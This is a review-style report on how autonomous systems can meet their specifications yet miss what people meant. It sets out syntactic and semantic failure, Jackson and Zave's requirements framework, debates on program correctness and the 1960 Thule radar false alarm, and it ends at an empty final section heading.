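# Syntactic and semantic failure in autonomous systems: when a specification is met but its meaning is missed

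## The two kinds of failure and the words used for them

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a warehouse robot, is a machine that makes decisions without a person controlling each one. Its builders and buyers start from a specification, an explicit statement of what the machine must do, and test the machine against it. A machine can pass those tests and still do harm or do the wrong job. Sometimes its sensors fail to pick out something the specification names, such as a pedestrian. Other times the sensors work and the machine follows its rules exactly, but the rules leave out part of what people wanted. The roboticists William Smart and Cindy Grimm and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog call a failure to pick things out *syntactic* and a failure to turn human intentions into correct rules *semantic*. The distinction matters for how engineers repair a system and who should be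 held responsible for the damage it causes.

Grimm, Hartzog and Smart presented a paper on fault in autonomous systems in 2017 at We Robot, a conference on robots, law and policy, and a law journal published their article of the same title in 2021. In between, their *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (2018) worked through an invented example, a factory security robot, that is simple enough to show every step from a human word to a sensor reading.

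The robot patrols inside the building and raises an alarm if it finds anyone other than the security guard, who carries a pass. Grimm and colleagues begin by having the buyer list the nouns and verbs that the job needs. The engineers write beside each word what the machine will actually measure or do.

| Word in the specification | What the robot senses or does |
|---|---|
| Person | Finds a person-shaped blob with a line-of-sight infrared camera |
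| Equipment | Finds an obstacle, other than a wall, with a laser at knee height |
| Security pass | Picks up an RFID tag (a chip that a radio scanner can read) within ten feet |
| Patrol | Visits every place it can physically reach, at a set rate |
| Confront | Moves within three feet of the person and asks for a pass |
| Verify pass | Reads a known tag with the scanner |
| Raise alarm | Sends a wireless signal |

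The rules then combine the words. The robot always patrols. After it detects a person, it confronts them and then verifies their pass. If the verification fails, it raises the alarm.

The right-hand column contains no person or pass. The robot has a camera and a program that looks for blobs of a certain shape, and the designers are relying on those blobs to match people. An intruder who crouches to hide, a possibility that Grimm and colleagues raise, may not produce a person-shaped blob, in which case the robot rolls past. It has broken none of its rules, because the rule tells it to confront a person after detecting one, and it has detected no one. This is a syntactic failure. The laser can also miss tall, thin objects, and bright daylight interferes with it. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the buyer narrow the conditions of use, for instance by keeping thin objects in containers and the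 robot out of sunlit areas, or that the engineers add a second, vertical laser.

Suppose now that the detector never errs. The guard comes in, and the robot detects a person, approaches, asks for the pass, reads a known tag and returns to its patrol. Because the guard is still there, the robot detects a person again and repeats the challenge. Under these rules it will keep challenging the same guard all night, even with perfect sensors and no bugs in its program. Grimm and colleagues fix this with a new verb, *track*, which the buyer has to add to the specification. They find a similar problem when two people turn up at once, because the rules cover only one person. Fixing that takes an extra rule and a new modifier for the number of people.

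Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, consider the robot in a warehouse and find more gaps of this kind. If it sees someone walking down the street through the window, it should probably stay indoors. When it approaches a person, it has to stop at an appropriate distance, which may differ between the United States and Japan. A human guard can make these judgments without instruction, but someone has to choose a number or write a rule for the robot.

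The window example also shows how the two kinds of failure can contribute to each other. To leave passers-by alone, the robot must detect a person and then work out that the person is on the far side of the wall. The second step depends on the robot's estimate of its own position on the building plan, and Smart and colleagues point out that the robot's behaviour becomes unpredictable if that estimate is wrong. The buyer has fixed the rule by adding the word "outside", but that word, like "track", must be connected to sensor data, and the connection can fail.

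### Specification, requirement, intent and the people who hold them

A *specification* states explicitly what a machine must do, in terms of what it can sense and control. For the patrol robot, it is the set of rules and the vocabulary they are written in. A *requirement* is the condition in the world that the system should bring about. In this case, somebody must learn of any stranger in the factory. The robot cannot sense strangers, so the requirement and the specification are in different terms, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. *Intent* is broader than both and covers what designers, buyers or users meant, including what they never wrote down, such as the expectation that the guard can do his rounds in peace.

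An *implementation fault* occurs when a program departs from its specification. For example, if the rule requires the robot to ask for a pass before sending the alarm signal, but the robot sends the signal first, the fault is in the code. A *syntactic failure* occurs when the specification names a thing or action but ties it to a sensor reading or computation that does not reliably identify it. A *semantic failure* occurs when the machine follows the rules as written, but the rules do not express what people meant.

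Computer scientists had made part of this distinction well before anyone applied it to robots. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its functional specification, which describes that function. A system can fail because it doesn't comply with the description, or because the description didn't capture the function. The paper calls the second defect a specification fault. It can be an omission, such as the missing verb "track", or an error, such as an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. Judging failure by the function instead of the text creates a difficulty that also applies to everything later called semantic failure. People may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, by its effects, and they may disagree about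 whether it was one, so the paper accepts that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend and what they specify. The gap is part of the design and may do no harm for years. A semantic failure is an occasion when the gap shows in the system's behaviour. Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes: surroundings too complex and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The third cause fits the patrol robot well. No one had ever needed to tell a human guard not to question a colleague twice, so no one had that rule ready when the robot took over.

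Grimm and colleagues distinguish, by goals and skills, three parties who handle the specification between first idea and daily use. *Developers* build the sensors and algorithms and are largely indifferent to how others will use them. *Procurers* assemble these parts into an application. They understand the job and the technology well enough to connect them, without necessarily being expert in either. *End-users* know their own work and need no deep understanding of the technology. In the factory, the developer might be a firm that makes the person detector, the procurer a company that turns it into a patrol robot, and the end-user the security staff. One firm can fill two of these roles. End-users deal with procurers and procurers with developers, but end-users and developers don't deal with each other directly. A request from the factory is therefore translated twice before it becomes code,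 and knowledge of the sensors' limits must pass through the same parties to reach the end-users. Grimm and colleagues also list testing failures, where the parties neglect to check something, and warning failures, where they neglect to tell one another something.

### Where the words mislead

"Syntactic" is an unfortunate term because in programming it refers to form. Runestone Academy's *Three kinds of Errors*, a page from a beginners' course, defines a syntax error as a violation of the rules of the programming language, like a sentence with its verb missing. A syntactic failure in the sense of Smart and colleagues is different, since the code is well formed and runs. In a looser usage, people call a machine "syntactically correct" when it did exactly what its code specified, and call anything that then went wrong "semantic". That usage doesn't distinguish the robot that misses a crouching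 intruder from the robot that pesters the guard, since both are syntactically correct.

Grimm and colleagues use the term "syntactic" because they treat a specification as a little language. Its nouns, verbs and modifiers are the syntax, and the relationships built out of them are the semantics, so a syntactic failure is a failure at the level of the single word. Smart and colleagues also justify the term by noting that a camera delivers numbers without any meaning attached. The machine has to classify objects, such as red objects, faces or people, from this "low-level syntactic information" alone.

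The 2021 article itself defines syntactic failure in two ways. In the part that sets out the theory, it is a failure to correctly identify properties of the world or objects in it. In the introduction, Smart and colleagues say that it occurs when developers fail to tell procurers about the many ways in which a robot might misidentify things. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault*, a news item about the article, repeats only the second definition. Either failure can happen without the other. A developer may warn a procurer about every weakness of a detector that then misses an intruder, or may not mention a flaw that never causes an error. Smart and colleagues are writing about legal fault, so what matters to them is the failure to warn. This report uses "syntactic failure" only for the misidentification, because that has to come first in working out what happened inside a machine.

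"Semantic" causes a different confusion, because it can describe both faulty specifications and faulty code. In Roanoke College's *Semantic Errors*, another lesson for beginners, a program with a semantic error runs without reporting an error and does what the programmer told it to do, which is not what the programmer wanted. One of the lesson's examples is forgetting to divide by 100 when printing a percentage. If the specification called for a percentage, the specification was sound and the programmer implemented it incorrectly. Grimm and colleagues use the term just as broadly. For them, a semantic failure can arise because the procurer left a relationship out of the specification, or because of "an algorithmic/logic failure". The first requires a new specification and the second requires new code, usually from different people. In this report, such logic errors therefore count as implementation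 faults, and "semantic failure" covers only rules that the machine carried out as written.

Not every mishap discussed under the heading of the semantic gap is a semantic failure in this narrower sense. In discussing how hard it is to specify a self-driving car, Burton and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with machine learning using a classifier that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and rates it more likely to be a road sign. This mistake is syntactic, because the classifier fails to apply the word "pedestrian" to a pedestrian.

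The car industry has a third vocabulary, which separates faults from "functional insufficiencies". ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. It attributes these to functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of electrical and electronic parts, and it excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of both kinds of insufficiency: an incomplete specification of the distance to the vehicle in front, which makes the car follow too closely, and a front radar with too short a range. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that the drafters of ISO 21448 opposed treating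 insufficiencies as a kind of fault because the two need different countermeasures, and criticizes the resulting need for engineers to keep two sets of documents consistent.

This is close to the division between implementation faults, syntactic failures and semantic failures, but not the same. Weak steering is a performance insufficiency, yet the system need not misidentify anything. More importantly, the standards classify sensor problems by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of problems with cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser), assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and interference from the environment to ISO 21448. It still calls them all "faults" because they all corrupt what the vehicle perceives. If a damaged lens hides the intruder from the patrol robot one night and fog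 hides him the next, the standards would classify the two problems differently. Both are syntactic failures, because each time the robot's reading for "person" failed to pick out a person who was there.

### Three questions for any case

Neither Grimm and colleagues nor the car standards sort cases in exactly this way, but three questions keep the categories apart.

1. Did the program follow its specification?
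2. Did each term pick out the thing it names?
3. Did the rules express what people meant?

A "no" to question 1 indicates an implementation fault, a "no" to question 2 a syntactic failure, and a "no" to question 3 a semantic failure. A single accident can involve more than one of these, so all three questions are worth asking even if the answer to an earlier one is "no".

The questions call for different evidence. Answering Question 1 means comparing a program with its written specification, which an engineer who has the code, the logs and the specification can often do without visiting the factory. This is possible only if a written specification exists. Burton and colleagues observe that when a machine learns its behaviour from examples, its designers don't have to write that behaviour out, but they must then show that what the machine learned matches what they intended.

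Answering Question 2 requires knowing what was in front of the sensors. The answer is also a matter of degree. Grimm and colleagues expect a person detector to keep its rates of missed people and false alarms within agreed bounds, not to be perfect. In one scenario, they suggest that the robot should catch 80% of intruders, so a buyer who agrees to that figure accepts that one in five will get through. A single miss shows that the term failed on that occasion, but only a run of cases can show that the detector is worse than the buyer had reason to expect.

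Answering Question 3 requires evidence about people: what the procurer asked for, which scenarios the parties discussed, and what a user could reasonably assume. This question is the most open to argument, for the reason Avižienis and colleagues gave.

Some cases could fall under either question 2 or question 3. Suppose the robot confronts an intruder at three feet while the guard stands five feet behind him. The scanner, which reads tags up to ten feet away, recognises the guard's tag, and the robot moves on without raising the alarm. This failure can be called syntactic, because "verify pass" was supposed to check the pass of the person the robot confronted but accepted any known tag nearby. It can equally be called semantic, because nobody wrote a rule for two people standing together. An engineer who takes the first view will look for a scanner with a shorter range, while one who takes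 the second will rewrite the rules so that the robot deals with each person separately. Grimm and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they classify the problem with two people as semantic.

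## How a system can satisfy its specification and fail its requirement

The patrol robot's requirement is about strangers, while its rules are about blobs and radio tags. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out what has to connect a requirement to a machine's rules. Their account applies to any computer that senses or controls things outside itself. It divides the claim that a machine will do its job into separate statements, so that when the job goes wrong, an investigator can ask which statement was false.

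### The machine and the world

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, distinguish the machine, the hardware and software to be built, from its environment, the part of the world where people will feel and judge its effects. The two interact only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift. Its computer shares the motor switch and the sensors at each floor with the environment. It does not share the departure of a passenger who got tired of waiting, because no sensor detects it.

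Requirements usually concern things that the machine cannot sense. Lift passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the computer has no direct reading of the car's position. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will stop a quarter of an inch short of the floor. The specification can mention only the sensor and the motor switch, so the engineers need both distances to show that meeting it will give the passengers what they want.

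The general form of this reasoning is

**W, S ⊢ R**

- R is the requirement.
- S is the specification, which may mention only shared phenomena.
- W is the set of domain assumptions, statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does.
- The comma joins W and S as premises, and ⊢ means that R follows from them by logic.

Other authors write E, K or D instead of W. Jackson and Zave distinguish the statements using two terms from grammar. W is *indicative* because it describes how things are, while R and S are *optative* because they express wishes.

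Jackson insists that the relationship between W, S and R is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if W and S, then R" would be a claim about the world that might be true because of some fact nobody wrote down. For the entailment to hold, a person who knows nothing about lifts beyond what is written in W and S must be able to deduce R. A forgotten assumption then shows up as a gap in the deduction. Even a complete deduction guarantees R only if W is true and the machine behaves as S requires.

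### The password door

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, uses a door with an electronic lock. Its three statements are short:

- R: only authorised people enter.
- S: a valid password unlocks the door.
- W: only authorised people know valid passwords.

The computer can detect keystrokes and operate the lock, but it cannot detect who a person is or whether anyone has given them permission to enter.

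1. Someone has come in, so the door was unlocked.
2. A valid password unlocked it, by S.
3. Whoever typed the password knew it.
4. Only authorised people know valid passwords, by W, so the person who came in was authorised.

Writing out the argument shows that the three statements don't support it on their own. A lock that opened to any password would satisfy S as worded, so S must also state that nothing but the correct password unlocks the door. Step 1 assumes that there is no other way into the building, and step 3 assumes that nobody guesses the password. Step 4 assumes that the person who typed the password is the one who walked in, and that nobody followed them in. These assumptions all belong in W, and an engineer who attempts the deduction has a good chance of noticing them.

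Easterbrook imagines the same door in a care home, where elderly residents share their passwords because they can never remember them. The lock behaves as before, so S still holds and the software still passes every test. But W is now false, so step 4 fails. When an unauthorised person uses a borrowed password to get in, R fails too.

R can hold for a while even when an assumption is false. If the only residents who borrowed passwords were authorised, R would hold by luck, and the managers could believe for years that the lock was keeping strangers out. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, calls an assumption about how people ought to behave an *expectation*, and notes that someone may have to act to make it true, for instance by writing a procedure for people to follow. A rule against sharing passwords may be enough in an office, but in the care home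 a different kind of lock would probably work better than a stricter rule.

### Deriving a specification for a turnstile

In the door example, the specification is given and the task is to check whether it is good enough. Jackson and Zave instead start from a requirement and work toward a specification, using a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, then it keeps turning by itself and nudges the visitor inside. The computer can detect coins and pushes and can send lock and unlock signals, but it cannot detect when the visitor enters.

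The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments and that the machine never keep out anyone who has paid. It does not require payments and entries to alternate, because a teacher may want to put in coins for a whole class and then send the children through.

A specification must mention only shared phenomena, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. "Entries must never exceed payments" breaks all three rules, because the machine can't detect entries or make anyone insert a coin, and the condition also covers the future. Jackson and Zave reason about the mechanism to turn this requirement into a specification a programmer can use.

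1. The barrier allows only one push per entry, so pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push. At any moment the number of entries equals the number of pushes or is one less. Entries will therefore never exceed coins if *pushes* never exceed coins. This condition is stricter than the zoo's, but the machine needs it, because after a push it can neither stop the entry nor obtain another coin.
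2. Visitors control the pushes, but they can't push a locked barrier. That is certain only while unlock and lock signals alternate, starting with an unlock, since nobody has established what the mechanism does otherwise. The specification therefore requires the signals to alternate.
3. If the barrier is locked and there have been as many pushes as coins, the machine must not unlock it. If it is unlocked and the numbers are equal, the machine must lock it before the next push.
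4. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 before the next push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds in which to lock the barrier.
5. For the second requirement, the machine must not lock the barrier while a visitor has a coin in credit. If the barrier is already locked, the machine must unlock it within 250 milliseconds.

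The first requirement does not make the machine lock at once. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits, within its time limit, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. They admit that their steps are too informal to be a proof, but the steps show where each part of the specification comes from. The figure of 760 milliseconds depends entirely on the damping. Suppose the damper wears out and visitors can push again after half a second. A controller that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but someone can get in without paying. A false assumption about when an airliner's wheels turn played a similar part in a landing accident at Warsaw in 1993.

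### Two kinds of verification and two of validation

Easterbrook uses the same three statements to explain *verification*, which checks a solution against the stated problem, and *validation*, which checks the stated problem against the real world. Each consists of two checks:

1. Verification: does the program, running on its computer, satisfy S?
2. Verification: does S satisfy the stated R, if the stated W holds?
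3. Validation: have the engineers found and understood all the relevant requirements?
4. Validation: have they found and understood all the relevant facts about the world?

Check 1 can be entirely objective, meaning the result does not depend on who performs it, if the specification is precise enough. Engineers increasingly automate it. Check 2 can also be objective, but only if someone writes R and W precisely, which is difficult and expensive. Easterbrook says people usually do this check by hand, if at all. He considers checks 3 and 4 subjective by nature, because two people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the requirements really are.

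This seems too pessimistic about check 4. Jackson and Zave write their domain assumptions so that observation can refute them. For example, if two pushes occur without an entry between them, the first step of the turnstile derivation is wrong. A visit to the care home would show whether residents share passwords. But observation cannot show that the list of assumptions is complete. Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and run on the wheels in flight, which would mislead software that treats turning wheels as a sign of being on the runway. Engineers can only judge how likely and how serious such surprises are. In check 3, by contrast, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what they want.

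### Where each kind of failure breaks the argument

In the patrol robot's table of nouns and verbs, the words on the left, such as "person", belong to the requirement, and the readings on the right, such as a person-shaped blob, belong to S in Jackson and Zave's sense. Each row is an assumption in W, for instance that the camera shows a person-shaped blob exactly when a person is there.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example from the patrol robot | Check that should find it |
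|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation fault | The machine does not behave as S requires | It sends the alarm before asking for a pass | 1 |
| Syntactic failure | An assumption in W that ties a word to a reading is false | A crouching intruder produces no person-shaped blob | 4 |
| Semantic failure in the rules | R does not follow, even though W is true and the machine obeys S | Two people arrive and the rules cover only one | 2 |
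| Semantic failure in the requirement | R does not state what people want | The robot finds every stranger but challenges the guard all night | 3 |

The match is imperfect, partly because Grimm and colleagues allow a specification to contain the word "person", which Jackson and Zave would exclude from S. In the care home, if the buyer's specification was "open to authorised people" and the engineers tied "authorised" to a valid password, the failure is syntactic, because that reading did not pick out the right people. If the specification was "open to a valid password", the failure is semantic, because the lock recognised everything it had to. The lock and the intruder are the same in both versions, and under the entailment so is the diagnosis, a false assumption about who knows the passwords.

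Identifying the false assumption also helps when a guard's tag gets an intruder past the robot. That failure could count as syntactic or semantic, but the false assumption is easy to state: a known tag within ten feet belongs to the person the robot has confronted.

Some false assumptions fall outside the classification. When the turnstile's damper wears out, the computer still correctly identifies coins and pushes, and its rules still express what the zoo meant. But the designers assumed the damper would work, and it no longer does.

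### The requirement is a text too

If success means a completed deduction from well-founded assumptions, the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded, as Zave claims. But the R in the deduction is a sentence that somebody wrote, which may misstate what people want, and the deduction doesn't test whether it does. According to University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper on the framework defines a requirement as a property "intended to express the desires of the customer", so a property can count as a requirement even if it fails to express those desires.

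Even the turnstile has this weakness. Jackson and Zave define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier all the way and so gets into the zoo. A visitor who climbs over the barrier has therefore not "entered". The zoo could fill up with people who had not paid even if entries never exceeded payments, every assumption was true, and the machine worked perfectly.

Jackson and Zave know that their requirement is a choice. They ask whether it is really about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits, and even whether the developers might recommend free entry. They define the basic terms explicitly, which settles what the requirement is about but not whether the zoo should have wanted it. Jackson also recommends building requirements from terms that people can apply reliably, because everyday words turn out to be vague when examined. In an airline management system,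 for example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight still counts as a flight. However, the events that are easiest to recognise may not be the ones the customer cares about.

One remedy is to ask what the requirement is for. Van Lamsweerde does this with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is to release the brake when the engine speed rises, and a simple specification achieves it. The higher goal is to release the brake when, and only when, the driver wants to start. Using the requirement to meet this goal assumes that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press it only when they want to start. On a hot day the air conditioning raises the engine speed, so the system releases the brake before the driver is ready to go, which meets the requirement but not the goal.

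Asking about the goal turned a poorly chosen requirement into a false assumption, which engineers can look for. Van Lamsweerde recommends searching systematically, by negating each doubtful assumption and working out what could make the negation true. But the chain of goals has to end, and the highest goal is also a sentence that someone wrote. Whether people have a settled intention for it to match is a separate question. *The Engineering Roles of Requirements and Specification* makes a related criticism of the reference model that Jackson and Zave published with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000, arguing that it separates requirements from specifications without explaining how the separation helps to assure that a system is valid.

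### Learned components

Machine learning makes both S and W harder to write. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that engineers struggle to define what a component should do when its inputs or outputs have many dimensions, as images do. Their assumptions about where the system will operate often remain implicit in the choice of training data. If the training pictures contain few children, the developers have implicitly assumed that children are rare or look enough like adults. The paper proposes recording domain knowledge as a causal model, from which engineers could derive data requirements and rules for checking the system while it runs.

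Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the entailment to a simulated car. A learned detector looks for pedestrians, and a conventional controller brakes when the detector is confident enough. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing, distance and direction, searching for scenes within the intended operating conditions where the car violated its requirements. They treat each scene they found as a counterexample to the claim that W and S ensure R. The original detector's failures were syntactic. It was fairly reliable with adults but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. In 50% fog it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late.

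A counterexample shows that S, W or R must change, but not which one. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several changes to the system. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the scenes that had failed from 100% to zero in normal weather, while training on 50 hand-labelled failures made almost no difference. They also kept the detector unchanged and had the car start braking at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85%, which reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs).

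Bennaceur and colleagues report that a larger detector was more accurate but delayed braking at short distances because its processing took 7.22 milliseconds instead of 5.62. At 50 km/h a car travels only about two centimetres in the extra time, so the delay probably had some other cause as well. All the figures come from one simulator and small samples, with only five fog runs for each type of pedestrian in the initial tests. They show that the method can find and sort failures in a simple case, but they provide little evidence of how safe a real car would be.

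Bennaceur and colleagues also revised W and R by setting explicit limits on visibility and requiring different degrees of braking at different levels of certainty. Such revisions can repair the deduction without making anyone safer. If the designers declare extreme fog to be outside the operating conditions, a collision in extreme fog no longer violates the requirement, but pedestrians benefit only if someone keeps the car off the road in those conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues leave these decisions to engineers and the people affected, and use software only to group the failures for them.

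They also use S differently from Jackson and Zave. Their S includes the training data, the trained model, the confidence thresholds and the control logic, so it is closer to the system itself than to a description of what the system should do. Check 1 then has nothing to compare the detector with. Failure to detect a child can show that the car failed its requirement, but not that the detector departed from its specification.

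*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) reports that developers of systems built on language models increasingly write requirements directly as test datasets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, which they run throughout the system's life as an "executable specification". This partial substitute makes it possible to apply check 1 again. However, R and S become one document, so a mistake in the rubric affects both the system's target and the test that should reveal the mistake. A good score also supports conclusions about real use only if the test cases resemble it.

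Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, doubts that anyone can settle a language-model agent's specification in advance, because a request such as "prepare for a business trip" is too incomplete. He proposes completing the specification at the moment of use by adding company policies, manuals and past records, and then having the agent act, verify the result and refine its next step. Verification has to check the actual outcome, because a booking system may report that it accepted a request although no ticket exists. The agent should therefore look for the confirmation email, and the traveller should approve the final itinerary. This approval is a form of validation, since only the traveller can say whether this was the trip they wanted.

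Park supports the proposal with two worked scenarios, one about travel and one about industrial equipment, and calls them a conceptual proof. He expects repeated rounds of repair to bring the agent ever closer to its requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues also repair their system in rounds, but they warn that it may never settle, because a repair in one place can cause a new violation in another. When they adjusted their first detector to miss fewer children, the car braked unnecessarily more often.

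## Whether what was meant can be a standard of correctness

Anyone who says the patrol robot's rules were wrong because they let it challenge the guard all night is judging them by an outside standard, most obviously what people meant. Many computer scientists would rather keep intent out of the definition of a correct program, and they have good reasons.

### Correctness as conformity

In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argues that users of a program can rely only on properties that somebody has stated. He observes that people learn to use a hammer by using it, because a slightly different swing gives a slightly different blow, but nobody can use a mathematical theorem safely without knowing the exact conditions under which it holds. He thinks programs are more like theorems, because a small change in what someone types can change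 the output completely, and there are too many possible inputs for anyone to get a feel for them.

The specification states those properties. Dijkstra treats it as a contract and a "logical firewall" between users and programmers. Users may rely on it without knowing how the program works, and programmers may meet it in any way they like without knowing who will use the program or where. If the specification is sound and the program doesn't meet it, he blames the programmer. If the specification is clear but describes a clumsy or barely adequate tool, he considers the user a victim of circumstances. He blames both for an ambiguous specification, because both should have noticed the ambiguity.

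Mathematics can in principle settle whether a program meets its specification, but not whether a program that does so will be "pleasant" to use in an environment that nobody has formally described. The blogger egdaylight reports that Dijkstra later called the step from an informal problem to a formal specification the "Pleasantness Problem". Unpleasantness can include something as serious as an intruder in the factory, and Dijkstra expressly refuses to say that either correctness or pleasantness matters more. He objects to dealing with both at once, because only correctness is open to scientific treatment. In a later talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he called a program on its own "no more than half a conjecture". The other half is the specification, without which there is nothing to prove.

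In *Specification* (2011), the philosopher Raymond Turner argues that a text becomes a specification when people give it authority over the thing they are building. If a robot doesn't move as specified, the robot is at fault. A scientific description can look the same on paper but lacks this authority, so an astronomer's description is at fault if the planet doesn't move as described.

The conformity view therefore has a reasonable answer to the case of the pestered guard. When the buyer adds the verb "track", she replaces one specification with another. The old program was correct by the old text and is incorrect by the new one, so no further standard is needed. The conformity view also protects developers, who could never know their work was finished if buyers could judge it by whatever they turned out to have meant.

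The answer leaves out the buyer's reason for replacing the text. She would say that the old rules didn't do what they were for. If a specification has authority because people gave it some, they presumably had a purpose in doing so, and it makes sense to ask whether the text serves that purpose. A proof can't answer that question, because the purpose, unlike the text, isn't written down. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their critique of program verification by asking how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness is the same as a vague intuitive feeling for it.

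### What a proof of correctness proves

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues that calling a program "correct" suggests more than a proof can show. People who build computer systems model the part of the world that concerns them, keeping some features and ignoring the rest, and then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, but it doesn't show whether the model fits the world. Smith's example is traffic lights that detect cars by the metal in them. A bicycle contains too little iron to be detected, so the cyclist waits at a red light even if the controller has been proved correct.

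His factoring example shows that the trouble can arise even when the specification describes nothing physical. Suppose the specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to say that neither factor may be 1. After that correction, the program could still return −1 and −14. A third version, limited to positive numbers, would have no answer for 13, and the example leaves open what the program should do then.

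The proof establishes only that two descriptions agree, so Smith wants computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", a name he considers "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He argues that simulation has the same limit, because a simulated world is built from the same kind of model.

Dijkstra could accept nearly all of this. He too says that the specification may be wrong, and that mathematics applies only to the formal description. But he thinks scientists are right to confine themselves to the question they can answer, while Smith worries that generals and politicians who hear that a missile system is "correct" will take it to mean that the system will do what they want. Proving the entailment W, S ⊢ R partly addresses Smith's complaint, because engineers must write down their assumptions about the world, but they will still write them in terms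 of the features they thought to include.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that Smith's argument did not support such a sweeping conclusion. A description can leave things out without distorting what remains. For example, "my jacket is red" is true even if the speaker doesn't mention its size. And if engineers can tell that a model fits the world badly, they must have some access to the world apart from the model, so they can sometimes describe the world directly in the specification. Ladkin's clearest examples are programs that do pure mathematics, such as finding the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers, where one can prove that the requirement itself is right.

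Ladkin also shows how to write a rigorous specification for a system that includes fallible hardware or people. It can say "either the hardware has failed or the system does P", or "if the operators follow their procedures, the system does P". These statements help people work out whom to call when something breaks, although the second leaves open whether the operators will follow their procedures. He refutes the claim that nobody can ever prove that a system fulfils the intentions behind it. For systems such as missile warning, however, he agrees with Smith that requirements are the weak point and that people may be unable to establish precisely whether the system matches what its users intend.

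### The moonrise at Thule

Smith's main example occurred on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack. The cause turned out to be the rising moon. The many retellings differ in their details. The most detailed official account is in Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study by the US Air Defense Command (BMEWS was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System).

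The station had become operational four days earlier. It swept the sky with two fans of radar beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7. The moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. This set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time, at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado. But the system produced no predictions of where missiles would land, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers later stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer.

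Smith instead credits the common sense of officers who noted, among other things, that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) puts the system's stated certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent and notes that some accounts describe calm and others panic. Gene McManus, a former radar technician at Thule, recalls in *BMEWS* (1996) that the doors of the Cheyenne Mountain command centre stayed locked for hours. He is probably misremembering, because Ray places the headquarters in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base.

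More importantly, the accounts disagree about what went wrong inside the machine. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the radars "worked up to every specification" and that the moon's echoes, arriving after 2.6 seconds, looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles. If so, the failure was syntactic, like the patrol robot's failure to detect a crouching intruder, because the system tied the word "missile" to a kind of echo that the moon also produced. McManus says that the angles and speeds did not match a missile's, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. The failure would then be one of capacity. The absence of impact predictions fits his version slightly better, but doesn't prove it.

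On either version, people could easily say that the system had done something they didn't want. The written requirement would have been less help. According to Ray, the Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The moon is neither, so a strict reader could have declared the station compliant. Smith argues that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have revealed the problem, which is plausible because the same people who hadn't thought of the moon would have written them. The list was still incomplete after the moon was added. Satellites and their fragments soon set off more false alarms, and engineers installed a modification to exclude them in July 1961.

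### Why the machine cannot settle the matter

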